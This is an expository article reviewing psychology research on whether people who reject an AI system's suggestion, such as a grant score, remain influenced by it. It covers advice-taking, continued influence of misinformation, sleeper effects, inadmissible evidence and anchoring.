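# Whether human overseers stay swayed by AI suggestions they have already rejected

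## What does it mean to be swayed by a suggestion one has rejected?

People now check a lot of work that AI systems have done or drafted. They are usually expected to keep what is sound and discard what they find wrong, but a suggestion they reject may still influence them. Suppose a reviewer scores grant applications from 1 to 10 with the help of an AI assistant, which gives one application a 9. She reads its reasoning, notices that it credits the applicants with a pilot study they never ran, and dismisses the score. She then gives the application a 6, when she would have given it a 5 without the assistant.

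Anyone reading the file later would see that the reviewer caught a mistake and overruled it, which she did. The extra point is easy to miss because nobody, including her, ever sees the 5 she would have given without the suggestion.

The reviewer is an overseer, meaning a person who judges, corrects or approves what an AI system produces. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it, and she appears to have done so. The AI's 9 is a suggestion, meaning anything an AI system offers towards the overseer's judgment, whether a score, a line of code or an argument. Residual influence is the difference between her judgment after rejecting the suggestion and the judgment she would have made if she had never seen it. She gave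 a 6 and would otherwise have given a 5, so the residual influence is one point towards the AI. If the bad reasoning had annoyed her into giving a 4, the residual influence would be one point away from the AI, which is a form of overcorrection.

Calling a reviewer "swayed" does not imply that the reviewer made a mistake. An assistant with a good record may have detected something real about the application even though one of its stated reasons was false, and a reviewer who allows for that is behaving sensibly. Determining how much of the shift in judgment is justified in this way requires a comparison with people who never saw the suggestion.

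### Declined, disbelieved and discredited suggestions

A rejected suggestion can be declined, disbelieved or discredited. An overseer declines a suggestion when she sees it and does not use it, whatever she thinks of it. A programmer who types past an autocompletion has declined it, perhaps because it was wrong or because she already knew what she wanted to write. An overseer disbelieves a suggestion when she judges it to be wrong, as the grant reviewer did with the 9. A suggestion is discredited when someone tells or shows the overseer that it is false or carries no information, for example when the vendor writes to say that a bug had filled the score column with random digits.

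There are good reasons to think that a finding about one of these doesn't carry over to the others. Suppose programmers drift towards the style of completions they declined. Some of them may have liked the style but not pressed the key, so the drift could be ordinary persuasion, and it would tell us little about completions they thought were bad. Disbelief raises a different problem because it comes in degrees. A reviewer who is fairly sure that the 9 is wrong still has some reason to move a little, unlike one who is certain.

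Discredited suggestions give the cleanest test, since nobody has a reason to change their judgment because of a random digit. They are also the least like an overseer's normal work. A random digit comes with no argument, whereas the 9 came with several paragraphs of reasoning, most of which the reviewer read and only part of which she refuted. She might ignore the digit completely and still be influenced by the paragraphs. Or people might be swayed by any number, even a random one, but be well protected against a conclusion once they have worked through the argument for it and found the flaw.

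A person can also meet one grade of rejection without meeting another. A reviewer who hears that the 9 was random may still think the application is excellent, and so believe a discredited suggestion. People short of time sometimes accept suggestions they disbelieve. If an experiment records only what participants did, or only what the experimenter told them, we have to guess what they believed.

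### The judge-advisor experiment

Much of the measurement in this area comes from one experimental design, the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) describes the usual form. A participant, the judge, makes an estimate on her own, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final estimate, for which she alone is responsible. In many studies the advice is just computer-generated numbers or answers from an earlier experiment, so researchers had to change little in the design to study AI advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) follows the same steps with AI predictions about people's profiles, and adds confidence ratings before and after the advice.

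The standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives an example in which a judge first estimates 150, receives advice of 163 and ends at 155. She has moved 5 of the 13 units towards the advice, so the weight on the advice is 5 ÷ 13, or about 0.38. Her final estimate is therefore an average of the two numbers, with 38% of the weight on the adviser's and 62% on her own. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 that she adopted it.

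If we use the grant reviewer's unaided 5 as her first estimate, the same formula gives a weight of (6 − 5) ÷ (9 − 5) = 0.25. According to Himmelstein and Budescu, the average weight in such experiments is commonly between 0.2 and 0.3. So a reviewer who believes she has rejected the 9 has moved about as far as participants typically move for advice they were free to use. We cannot tell from the weight alone whether someone rejected a suggestion and was swayed anyway, or deliberately used it with caution.

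When the advice is very close to the first estimate, the formula's denominator is tiny and the ratio can become very large, so researchers trim it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports weights of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert, after dropping cases where the advice was less than five units from the first estimate and truncating the ratios to between 0 and 1. This is reasonable for measuring how much people use advice, but in a study of rejected advice, truncation hides movement away from the suggestion. A reviewer who went from 5 down to 4 on seeing the 9 has a weight of −0.25, which truncation changes to 0, as if she had ignored the suggestion.

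This measure also differs from residual influence because it uses the judge's first estimate to stand in for what she would have concluded without advice. The estimate is usually a decent substitute, but people sometimes change their answers simply because they are asked twice, and having committed to a number may also make them less willing to change it. In real reviews, the AI's score is often on the screen from the start, so there is no first estimate to compare with.

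### What a record of overrides leaves out

Many systems log only whether the person accepted or overrode the AI. In the grant reviewer's case, the log would record an override but not the point she added. Treffenstädt similarly criticizes experiments that count how often a judge's final decision matches the advice, because the count is too coarse to detect small differences in how much advice people take. A rejected suggestion can also change more than a person's estimate.

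A rejected suggestion can also change a person's confidence. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* treats a shift in confidence as a second way of using advice, alongside moving the estimate. For example, in *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) gave 81 people eight short descriptions of symptoms each. Participants picked one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, heard a scripted recommendation from an AI symptom checker, and then chose and rated again. The AI contradicted them on half of the trials. They switched in 45.7% of those trials and kept their own diagnosis in the remaining 176. All 176 would count in an override log as cases where the AI changed nothing, yet confidence in these trials fell by an average of 0.36 points.

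That drop is modest, and some of it may have other causes. People who stuck to their diagnosis were probably surer of it at the start, and high ratings tend to fall a little when people are asked again. The study had no group that answered twice without advice, so there is no way to tell how much of the drop this explains. Participants also weren't asked whether they thought the AI was wrong, so they may have declined its diagnosis without disbelieving it. Still, lost confidence could affect what an overseer does next. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people whose answer differed from the AI's switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their initial confidence was lowest and 35.9% of the time when it was highest. If shaken confidence works like low initial confidence, an overseer who rejects a suggestion could be easier to sway when the system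 repeats it or adds an explanation.

The effect on confidence can also outlast the AI's involvement. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people predict incomes in three blocks of 40 tasks, first alone, then with an AI that stated its confidence, then alone again. Their confidence moved towards the AI's level in the middle block and stayed closer to it in the last one. The result covers both advice people followed and advice they rejected, so it is only indirect evidence about rejection, but a log of individual decisions would not have recorded this shift in confidence.

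A suggestion can also change whether people answer at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes experiments in which participants could suspend judgment. Paying them for accuracy made them more likely to override the AI, and they got more answers right. But they still said "I don't know" less often than people without AI advice, an effect that override rates alone would miss.

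An effect on the reviewer's attention is the hardest to see. If the assistant praises an application's methods, she may spend her half hour on the methods and skim the budget. She can then reject the assistant's praise and still miss a problem in the budget.

### How this differs from over-reliance

Over-reliance, the better-known failure, occurs when a person accepts a wrong answer from an AI. Researchers can measure it by counting how often people switch to the AI's answer when it differs from their own, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* does. This measure counts people who keep their own answer as successes when the AI is wrong. Residual influence is any effect the rejected suggestion still has on those people.

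A formula in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes the usual assumption explicit. Write h for the person's accuracy when working alone and a for the AI's accuracy. Let f be the rate at which a person who was right takes wrong advice, and t the rate at which a person who was wrong takes right advice. The accuracy of the pair is then

h·a + h·(1 − a)·(1 − f) + (1 − h)·a·t

The middle term covers cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person rejected the advice. With h = 0.7, a = 0.8 and f = 0.3, it comes to 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7, or about 10 cases in 100. In the formula, a person who rejects the advice returns to her original judgment, so all of these cases count as correct.

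This is right when a question has two possible answers and the reviewer answers before seeing the AI's. Someone who says "benign", hears "malignant" and rejects it still says "benign", because there is no answer in between. On a ten-point scale, a reviewer who rejects a 9 has nine other scores to choose from, and may not give the one she would have chosen alone. She could reject every wrong suggestion, and so show no over-reliance, yet still give scores that lean towards the AI's.

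### Deciding whether to use advice, and then how far to move

Whether a rejected suggestion should have any effect depends partly on how people process advice. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) propose in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* that people do this in two stages. In the activation stage, they decide whether to use the advice at all. Only those who decide to use it reach the integration stage, where they decide how far to move toward it.

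In a test of the idea, more than 1,100 crowdworkers answered questions such as which city a photograph showed or whether a comment was sarcastic by setting a slider between two possible answers. They then all saw the same advice, labeled as coming from an AI for half of them and from people for the other half, and could move the slider. The label changed how often they moved it. On photographs of cities, 54.5% of responses shifted under the AI label and 48.2% under the human one. On sarcasm, where participants expected people to do better than machines, the figures were 34.0% and 39.8%. Among those who changed their answer, the label made no detectable difference to how much weight they gave the advice.

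Read literally, the account implies that rejected advice has no influence on the answer itself. Advice rejected at the first stage never reaches the second, so a person's final estimate should equal their initial one. The account also implies that a warning that lowers trust in the AI would make more people ignore its suggestions, but those who still used them would shift their estimates about as far as before.

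The problem is that the study defines turning the advice down as hardly moving. Vodrahalli and colleagues count a participant as activated if she moved the slider by at least 3.5% of its length, and everyone else as not using the advice. The grant reviewer's one-point shift covers 11% of a scale from 1 to 10, so they would class her as having used the 9, although she would say she had rejected it. To test the prediction on rejected suggestions, an experiment has to ask people what they think of the advice and measure their movement separately.

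Many people do seem to leave their estimate exactly as it was after seeing advice. In Himmelstein and Budescu's related model, people first choose whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and only those who compromise average the two numbers. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, applied such a model to over 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise was the most common choice overall, but in some studies participants declined more often than they compromised. These results are evidence against the idea that every suggestion shifts every estimate. They don't show whether advice affects the confidence of people who decline it, or whether some people decide against a suggestion after it has already shifted the number they have in mind, as research on anchoring (the pull of a number seen earlier) would lead one to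 expect.

### Where overseers meet suggestions

One area where the question comes up is scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people, often with AI help, judge systems more capable than themselves. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of debate, in which AI systems argue for and against a claim and a human judge weighs the arguments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading lab using such protocols in production, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that a judge in real use will often see the model's answer before or during the evaluation, or have a fair idea of what it is.

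Red-teaming is the search for a system's failures before others find them. A red-teamer may use an AI tool to propose attacks or to grade whether a reply was harmful. She can reject the proposals and overrule the grades, and still end up searching in the areas the tool suggested.

In AI-assisted review, a system first reads the material and offers a score, a finding or a draft. Then a person decides what to do with it. Gaube and colleagues mention a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report. She starts from the AI's text, and unless she looked at the scan beforehand, there is no record of what she would have written without it.

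## Why does information keep its effect after people learn that it is false?

Psychologists studied how well people discard false information long before people had AI suggestions to reject. In a typical experiment, participants receive some information, learn that it was false, and then make a judgment that it could affect. Because the information is discredited in the strict sense, these experiments are a good place to look for the causes of residual influence, although their participants judged suicide notes and warehouse fires rather than AI output.

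Researchers have proposed four explanations. People may have found their own reasons for believing the false claim. The correction may leave them without an explanation for part of what happened. They may forget the correction sooner than the claim, or they may try to allow for the claim's influence but misjudge its size. All four could apply to the same person, but they call for different remedies.

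### Explanations that outlive their evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, asked young women to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity. They then told each participant that she had succeeded or failed, a verdict they had assigned at random. They later explained this thoroughly, and participants understood and accepted the explanation. Yet those who had been told that they succeeded still rated their ability higher, and expected to do better in future, than those who had been told that they failed.

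Random assignment makes this result hard to explain away, because the two groups were equally good at the task on average and should have rated themselves about the same once the feedback was discredited. The study compared false praise with false criticism rather than with no feedback, so it doesn't quite measure residual influence as defined earlier. It shows that the discredited feedback still mattered, but not whether the praise or the criticism had the larger effect.

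The first experiment, with 60 high school students, could not rule out pride as an explanation. In the second, with 144 undergraduates, some participants only watched another student do the task and overheard both her feedback and the explanation that it was false. These observers also held on to their first impression of her ability, although their own pride was not at stake.

Ross and colleagues suggested that people explain an outcome to themselves as soon as they hear it. A student who believes she did well may recall that friends confide in her, or that she once noticed a classmate's distress before anyone else did. These memories can be accurate. When she learns that the score was random, she loses her original reason for looking for them, but they still seem to show that she is perceptive. Psychologists call this effect belief perseverance.

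The suicide-note experiments did not vary how much explaining people did, but a later study by Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz (1977) tested the effect of explaining more directly. Participants read a patient's case history and explained why an event, such as a suicide, had happened later in the patient's life. They then learned that the event was hypothetical and that nobody knew what had actually happened to the patient. They still considered the event they had explained more likely. Even participants who knew from the start that the event was invented did so, which suggests that working out how something could be true is enough to make it seem more plausible.

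It can help to explain to people why false information keeps its effect, as well as telling them that it is false. In their second experiment, Ross and colleagues compared an ordinary debriefing, which only explained that the feedback was false, with a "process" debriefing, which also described perseverance and its causes. The process debriefing was generally enough to remove the participants' mistaken beliefs about themselves. Greenspan and Loftus (2022), who reviewed research on debriefing, describe another false-feedback study in which the effect survived the standard debriefing and the process version did better. They conclude that most early work found that standard debriefings did not completely undo such manipulations.

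The effect that remains after an ordinary retraction varies a great deal. In *Enhancing misinformation correction* (2024), 876 people rated their opinion on an issue before reading misinformation, after reading it, and again after a retraction. Their average rating rose from 4.08 to 4.82, then fell to 4.62. The retraction removed 0.20 of the 0.74 points that the misinformation had added, or a little over a quarter. Most studies find a much more complete recovery. The figures compare people with their own earlier answers, so part of the remaining difference could come from thinking about the issue for longer.

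More demanding corrections can work better. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (2024) reports that standard debriefings are especially likely to fail on partisan content, where people already hold stronger beliefs. A comprehensive correction, followed by a required affirmation that the content was false, brought beliefs back to baseline. The affirmation makes this result hard to interpret, because someone who has just had to state that a claim is false may be reluctant to contradict herself right afterward. The researchers leave open whether the change was sincere or lasting.

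Explaining a deception does not necessarily relieve the feelings it caused. In a doctoral dissertation, Miketta excluded people from a virtual ball-tossing game and then gave them a debriefing that researchers regarded as especially effective. Their mood did not recover at once, and some effects persisted for several hours. A similar case might be a reviewer who doubts her competence because of an AI critique and then learns that the critique was baseless.

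### The gap that a correction leaves

Other experiments use a story in which the false information explains what happened. Connor Desai (2022) describes the standard task, in which participants read a report of an event such as a warehouse fire. An early passage gives the cause as carelessly stored flammable materials, and a later passage retracts this. Participants then answer questions about the event. The tendency to keep drawing on the retracted cause is called the continued influence effect.

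Johnson and Seifert's 1994 experiments, published as *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, shaped much of the current research. Participants read a series of short messages about a fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet. Later messages described details that fitted this false cause, such as explosions and thick, oily smoke, before another stated that the closet had been empty. When asked questions such as why the fire had been so intense, many participants still referred to the paint or the gas, although they could report the correction when asked about it.

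Johnson and Seifert found that people who received the correction immediately after the false message relied on that message about as much as people who received the correction later. This counts against the explanation that readers draw many conclusions from the paint and gas before the correction arrives and then fail to revise them all, because an early correction would leave less time to draw them. Participants referred to the discredited materials much less when the messages supplied signs of arson as a cause in place of the paint and gas.

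This makes sense if people would rather keep a faulty explanation than have none. If the closet was empty, the smoke and explosions have no explanation until arson provides one. Johnson and Seifert, in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, also tested whether false information has more influence when it provides a story's causal structure than when it is only mentioned. According to Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, later research supports the prediction that it does, and an alternative cause often reduces the effect without eliminating it.

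A competing account attributes the effect to memory. People may store both the claim and the retraction, but recall the claim automatically and the retraction only with effort. A quick answer would then draw on the claim alone. Hey and colleagues tested this account against the idea that people never properly revise their understanding of the event. They had 435 people read about a waterworks that shut down because of dead fish in a river. One named reporter blamed toxic waste from a pharmaceutical company, and another later retracted the accusation. Each reporter was either a journalist with a record of accurate reporting or a blogger who had spread false information.

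The effect of the reporters' credibility depended on when readers learned about it. Some readers saw a description of each reporter just before his statement, while the others saw it only after reading the statement and answering questions about the event. Everyone then spent 45 minutes on unrelated tasks before rating claims such as whether the company should take responsibility. Readers who knew about the reporters in advance blamed the company more when the accuser was credible, and less when the person retracting the accusation was credible. Among readers who learned about them afterwards, neither reporter's credibility had a detectable effect.

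Readers seem to absorb a statement into their picture of events as they read it, and seldom revise that picture when they later learn that the speaker was unreliable. Readers in the late group learned the accuser's record before they reached the retraction. Yet even when they answered questions about the event right after the retraction, those who knew him to be an unreliable blogger answered much like those who knew him to be a trustworthy journalist. If people weighed their sources when making a judgment, this late information should have affected their answers.

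Hey and colleagues also found that people who knew nothing yet about the accuser believed him about as much as they believed the credible journalist. So people trusted the accuser by default, and the early warning made a difference. However, everyone in the experiment read both the accusation and the retraction, so it shows what makes continued influence stronger or weaker, but not how much readers' final views differed from those of people who never saw the accusation.

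Warning people about the effect partly protects them from it. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang, in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), began by giving some participants a detailed explanation of how retracted information keeps its influence. These participants relied on it less but did not stop. A general reminder that the facts in news stories are not always checked helped even less. Combining the detailed warning with an alternative cause reduced the influence further but did not eliminate it.

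### How large the effect is, and where it is missing

Misinformation has only a small effect, on average, after it has been corrected. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, the newest meta-analysis devoted to the continued influence effect itself. They found that corrections do not entirely eliminate the effect of misinformation (r = −0.05, p = 0.045). That correlation corresponds to a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the p-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the estimate is right, a typical correction removes most of the misinformation's effect.

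The effect varies a lot around that average, depending on conditions. Walter and Tukachinsky found corrections less effective when the misinformation came from a credible source, when people had seen it several times, and when time had passed before the correction. The finding about delay seems to conflict with Johnson and Seifert's result, but their delay lasted only a few messages in one sitting. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview, or came from the source of the misinformation.

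Estimates of how well corrections work against science misinformation depend heavily on which studies are averaged. In a 2023 meta-analysis of 245 effects, Chan and Albarracín found that corrections shifted beliefs by only 0.11 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26, and concluded that debunking is on average unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) dispute that null result in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. Chan and Albarracín (2025) replied by defending their decision to combine studies of belief perseverance, debunking and continued influence. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, has argued that averages over such different studies mean little.

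The two meta-analyses seem to contradict each other. Walter and Tukachinsky found that, on average, little influence remains after a correction, whereas Chan and Albarracín found that, on average, corrections achieve little. These findings could both be true if many of the false claims had little effect on people to begin with, because corrections would then have little influence to remove and little would remain afterward. Neither average shows what fraction of a suggestion's effect remains after an overseer rejects it, which is what she would want to know.

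The effect also fails to appear in some settings. Mickelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, ran three experiments in which participants formed an impression of a person, read one piece of damaging misinformation about him, and then saw a retraction. The misinformation had a strong effect before the retraction. Afterwards, one experiment showed a small continued influence, the other two showed none, and the pooled results were inconclusive. The misinformation fitted the rest of the description in every experiment, so a poor fit does not explain the result. The reason may be that a description of a person still makes sense without one of its details, while a fire without a cause is left unexplained, but this is a guess that the experiments did not test.

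Researchers have since looked for the same effect in other media, including deepfake videos that viewers know are fake. Overall, the older work suggests that discredited information often keeps a modest influence, whose size depends heavily on what purpose the information served for the person who believed it.

### Remembering the message and forgetting what was wrong with it

The continued influence experiments usually last an hour or less. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and his colleagues compared the opinions of American soldiers who had seen an army propaganda film with those of soldiers who had not. The difference was larger nine weeks after the film than five days after it, although persuasion normally fades. This kind of increase is called a sleeper effect. The researchers eventually proposed that the soldiers had discounted the film because of its source, and that the link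 between the film's content and its source had weakened over time.

In *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) pooled 72 data sets on messages that came with a reason to discount them, such as an unreliable author or a note that the conclusion was false. The messages still persuaded people. Right after reading, people who received both the message and the reason to discount it were 0.19 standard deviations closer to the message's position than people who had read nothing. When measured again, on average more than two weeks later, the gap was about 0.30 standard deviations.

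This need not be an error, because a dishonest author can make a good argument, and people can reasonably be persuaded by it on its merits. Most of these studies discredited the author rather than the content, so their situation is closer to that of an overseer who distrusts an AI system in general than one who has found its answer to be wrong.

They also found that agreement rose over time by 0.08 standard deviations among people with a reason to discount the message. It rose by just as much among people who had seen no message, so on average there was no true sleeper effect. Agreement with messages from trusted sources fell by 0.21. The overall average is misleading, though, because there was a real rise, of 0.25, in studies where the reason for doubt came after the message and readers were able and motivated to think about what they read.

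The same conditions made people look well protected at first. When careful readers learned of the problem last, the message initially moved them by only 0.11 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero, compared with 0.29 in the remaining studies. A researcher who stopped at the first measurement would have concluded that careful readers had almost completely discarded the message. For example, in one experiment from the meta-analysis (Gruder and colleagues, 1978), people read a message arguing for a four-day working week, and a disclaimer then cancelled its effect entirely, leaving them no more in favor than people who had seen no message. By the follow-up, their agreement had risen by 0.44.

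Kumkale and Albarracín attribute this to how much thought readers give each piece of information. A reader who thinks hard about an argument connects it to other things she knows, and those connections last. She usually gives much less thought to a disclaimer at the end, so it makes her reject the conclusion at first but fades sooner. If the disclaimer comes at the beginning, she either reads the argument with suspicion or decides that the disclaimer doesn't matter. Consistent with this explanation, in the 11 data sets that recorded memory for the reason to doubt, the effect was larger where fewer people remembered it.

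One small experiment also suggests a remedy. Just before asking participants for their opinions again, Kelman and Hovland (1953) reminded some of them who the unreliable speaker was. Agreement with him fell by 0.21 standard deviations among those who were reminded and rose by 0.11 among those who were not. Neither change is distinguishable from zero on its own, but the direction fits the theory, since a reminder should restore the forgotten link between the message and the speaker.

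The evidence has other weaknesses. The typical study had only 27 people in the group that received a reason to discount the message, and most participants were students. Many studies also combined the favorable conditions, so it is hard to tell whether repetition, prior knowledge or personal relevance caused the effect. Researchers still use the idea. In *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021), Grady, Ditto and Loftus applied it to warning labels on fake news and found that the warnings helped only briefly before partisan bias returned.

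### Correcting for a bias that nobody can see

A person who remembers the correction, accepts it and has a better explanation may still be influenced by the false information. In a review of the research, Wilson and Brekke (1994) called this problem mental contamination, which they defined as an unwanted judgment, feeling or action that results from mental processing a person is unaware of or cannot control. They argued that to undo it, a person has to notice that something has affected her judgment, want to correct it, know the direction and size of the effect, and have enough control over her response to adjust it.

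The grant reviewer who dismissed the AI's 9 could easily meet most of these conditions. She knows that she saw the score, she wants to be fair, and nothing stops her from entering a different number. But to correct her own score of 6, she has to know that the AI's score raised it by one point, and she has no way of finding that out. A 6 seems to her to be what the application deserves.

An older experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977) best illustrates why introspection doesn't help. They showed 118 students an interview with a college instructor who spoke with a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students denied that their liking for him had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version believed the reverse,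 that these features had made them dislike him.

A student in that position who wanted to correct her rating would have adjusted for the wrong thing. Wilson and Brekke concluded that people who try to remove a bias often correct too little, too much, or for a bias they don't have. They thought it safer to avoid the contaminating information than to try to undo its effect. Nisbett and Wilson didn't test that advice, since no one in their experiment tried to make a correction. The most direct tests of such corrections are anchoring experiments, which ask people to ignore a number they know is meaningless.

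Wilson and Brekke's account, unlike the others, predicts overcorrection. If people have to guess the size of an influence they can't perceive, some will guess too high. Sommers and Kassin reported something like this in 2001 among mock jurors who enjoyed effortful thinking. After hearing evidence that the judge then excluded as unreliable, these jurors tended to be more lenient towards the defendant than jurors who had never heard it.

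### When a judge tells the jury to disregard evidence

The closest older parallel to an overseer who has rejected an AI suggestion is a juror who hears evidence that the judge then rules inadmissible. The juror has to reach a verdict as if she had never heard it. Researchers can measure how well jurors do this by including a group that never hears the evidence, which is the same comparison that defines residual influence.

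Steblay and colleagues (2006) pooled 48 such studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts in the expected direction, and telling jurors to ignore it did not eliminate the effect. Jurors complied better when the judge gave a reason for the ruling. Evidence that one side challenged and the judge then allowed had even more influence than usual, perhaps because the dispute drew attention to it.

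Kassin and Sommers (1997) varied the reason mock jurors were given for disregarding evidence. The jurors read about a murder trial in which the case against the defendant was weak, apart from a wiretapped call in which he incriminated himself. The judge excluded the recording for some jurors because it was barely audible and for others because the police had obtained it illegally. Jurors who were told it was barely audible convicted about as rarely as those who never learned of it, while those who were told it was illegal convicted considerably more often.

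Jurors who were swayed by the illegal wiretap may have chosen to use it, so that result shouldn't be read as a failure to forget. A recording made without a warrant can still be a clear recording of a guilty man, and a juror who wants the right verdict may decide not to ignore it. The result for the inaudible recording suggests that people can set aside damaging evidence rather well once they accept that it tells them nothing. This is some of the strongest evidence against the idea that people can never discard what they have heard. The pooled figures for inadmissible evidence therefore mix people who couldn't disregard it with people who didn't want to.

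Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) gave hypothetical cases to 265 professional judges and compared those who had seen inadmissible material with those who had not. The judges often failed to disregard it, even though judges routinely rule on evidence and then decide the case themselves. A demand made during settlement talks affected the damages they awarded, which may be a case of anchoring. They were also influenced by a privileged conversation between a lawyer and a client, by the sexual history of a woman who had reported a rape, and by a plaintiff's old criminal conviction.

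In two of the cases, though, the judges succeeded. They ignored a confession that the police had obtained in violation of the suspect's right to a lawyer, and they decided whether the police had sufficient grounds for a search without being swayed by what the search turned up. Courts have detailed rules on both questions and judges have a lot of practice with them, which may have helped. That can't be the full explanation, because the rules on privileged conversations are also well known. The confession was probably true and highly damaging, and a juror in Kassin and Sommers's experiment might well have used it. The judges seem to have accepted that the rule was worth following even when it meant ignoring true information.

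The judges' results are more encouraging for overseers than the averages suggest, but they are also a reason for overseers not to be too confident that they can disregard a suggestion they have rejected. The judges had expertise and a duty to disregard the evidence in every case, but these were enough to keep it from influencing them in only some cases.

### What each mechanism predicts for a rejected suggestion

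If self-generated explanations are the cause, a rejected suggestion should have more influence the more the overseer has thought about why it could be right. Suppose the grant reviewer spends ten minutes looking for strengths that would justify a 9 before she notices the invented pilot study. She finds that the team is experienced and the question is important. Both points are true, and she keeps them after she rejects the score, but she hasn't looked as hard for weaknesses. A reviewer who notices the invented study in the first line should be less affected. Asking people to explain an AI's answer before they evaluate it could therefore backfire.

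On the causal-gap account, by contrast, a rejected suggestion should keep its influence mainly if it explained something. An AI might write in an incident report that a configuration change caused a server outage. An engineer who finds that the change happened after the outage will reject this explanation, but until she has another one, she may keep treating the configuration as suspect, for instance by assigning people to check it. Finding the real cause should sharply reduce the explanation's influence, though an overseer who is eager for a replacement may settle on another wrong explanation. A bare score explains nothing, so it should have little influence once rejected.

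On the sleeper account, a rejected suggestion may not affect a judgment made right after the rejection, but its influence appears later. The reviewer gives the application a fair 5 on Monday. When the committee meets two weeks later, she remembers that the applicants had run a promising pilot study but not that the AI made it up. An experiment that collects the final judgment within minutes cannot detect this problem. Careful reviewers who discovered the error only at the end would be most at risk. Showing the reason for rejection next to the suggestion whenever it reappears should help.

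The theory of mental contamination predicts that people will sometimes correct too little and sometimes too much, so an average can hide the errors. If half of the reviewers end up a point too close to the AI's score and the other half overcorrect by a point, the average residual influence is zero even though every reviewer's score is off by a point. Researchers would have to measure the spread of the scores as well as the average, and compare both with the scores of people who never saw the suggestion. They could not rely much on reviewers' own assurances that they had corrected for the AI.

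The courtroom studies suggest that reviewers' compliance will depend on why they are told to ignore an AI's scores. If a funder says that using the scores would be unfair to applicants who never agreed to automated assessment, reviewers who think the scores are accurate may go on using them, much as the jurors used the illegal wiretap. If the funder gives the same instruction but shows them that the scores were random digits, they should find it far easier to comply, because they know the scores are worthless.

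## Can people ignore a number from an adviser they know to be useless?

Even when reviewers know that an AI's scores were random digits, the digits may influence them through anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they saw earlier. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described the best-known example in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, in front of participants. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the 10 and 45% among people who saw the 65.

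Researchers often measure the effect with the anchoring index, which Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed in 1995. It divides the difference between the two groups' estimates by the difference between the two anchors. For the wheel, this gives (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 would mean that the wheel had no effect, and 1 would mean that the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. The index resembles the weight of advice, and 0.36 is at least as large as the weight people commonly give to real advice. The comparison is loose, though, because participants in the wheel experiment had not written down their own estimate before they saw the number.

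The index can be higher when the number carries information. *Fooling with facts* (2019), a large online experiment, reports an average of 0.61 for anchors that came as hints in an app. The hints had to be relevant to keep users interested, so participants had good reason to give them some weight. Implausible hints did not produce a smaller response, but answers varied more.

Professionals also show the effect. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making*, a review, describes an experiment in which judges read about a serious personal injury and decided how much to award in damages. Half first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case for failing to meet the $75,000 minimum for federal court. These judges awarded an average of $882,000, while those who never saw the motion awarded an average of $1,249,000.

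This is close to the situation of an overseer who rejects a suggestion. Judges who award $882,000 don't believe the case is worth less than $75,000, yet the average award was 29% lower among judges who had considered the $75,000 figure. The other group never saw that figure, so the difference fits the definition of residual influence. But the case was hypothetical, and a few very large awards can change an average a lot.

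Anchoring has held up better than many findings in psychology. A LessWrong discussion, *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, examines a replication that found a larger effect size than the original study but a smaller difference in people's average answers. This may be because the two studies calculated effect size differently. So the effect is real, but we can't predict from a large published effect size how many points a reviewer's score will move.

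### Why a meaningless number has an effect

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number and adjust, but stop too soon. Suppose someone would find any answer between 25% and 45% plausible. If she starts from 10, she would go up and stop at 25, the first plausible answer she reaches. If she starts from 65, she would go down and stop at 45 for the same reason.

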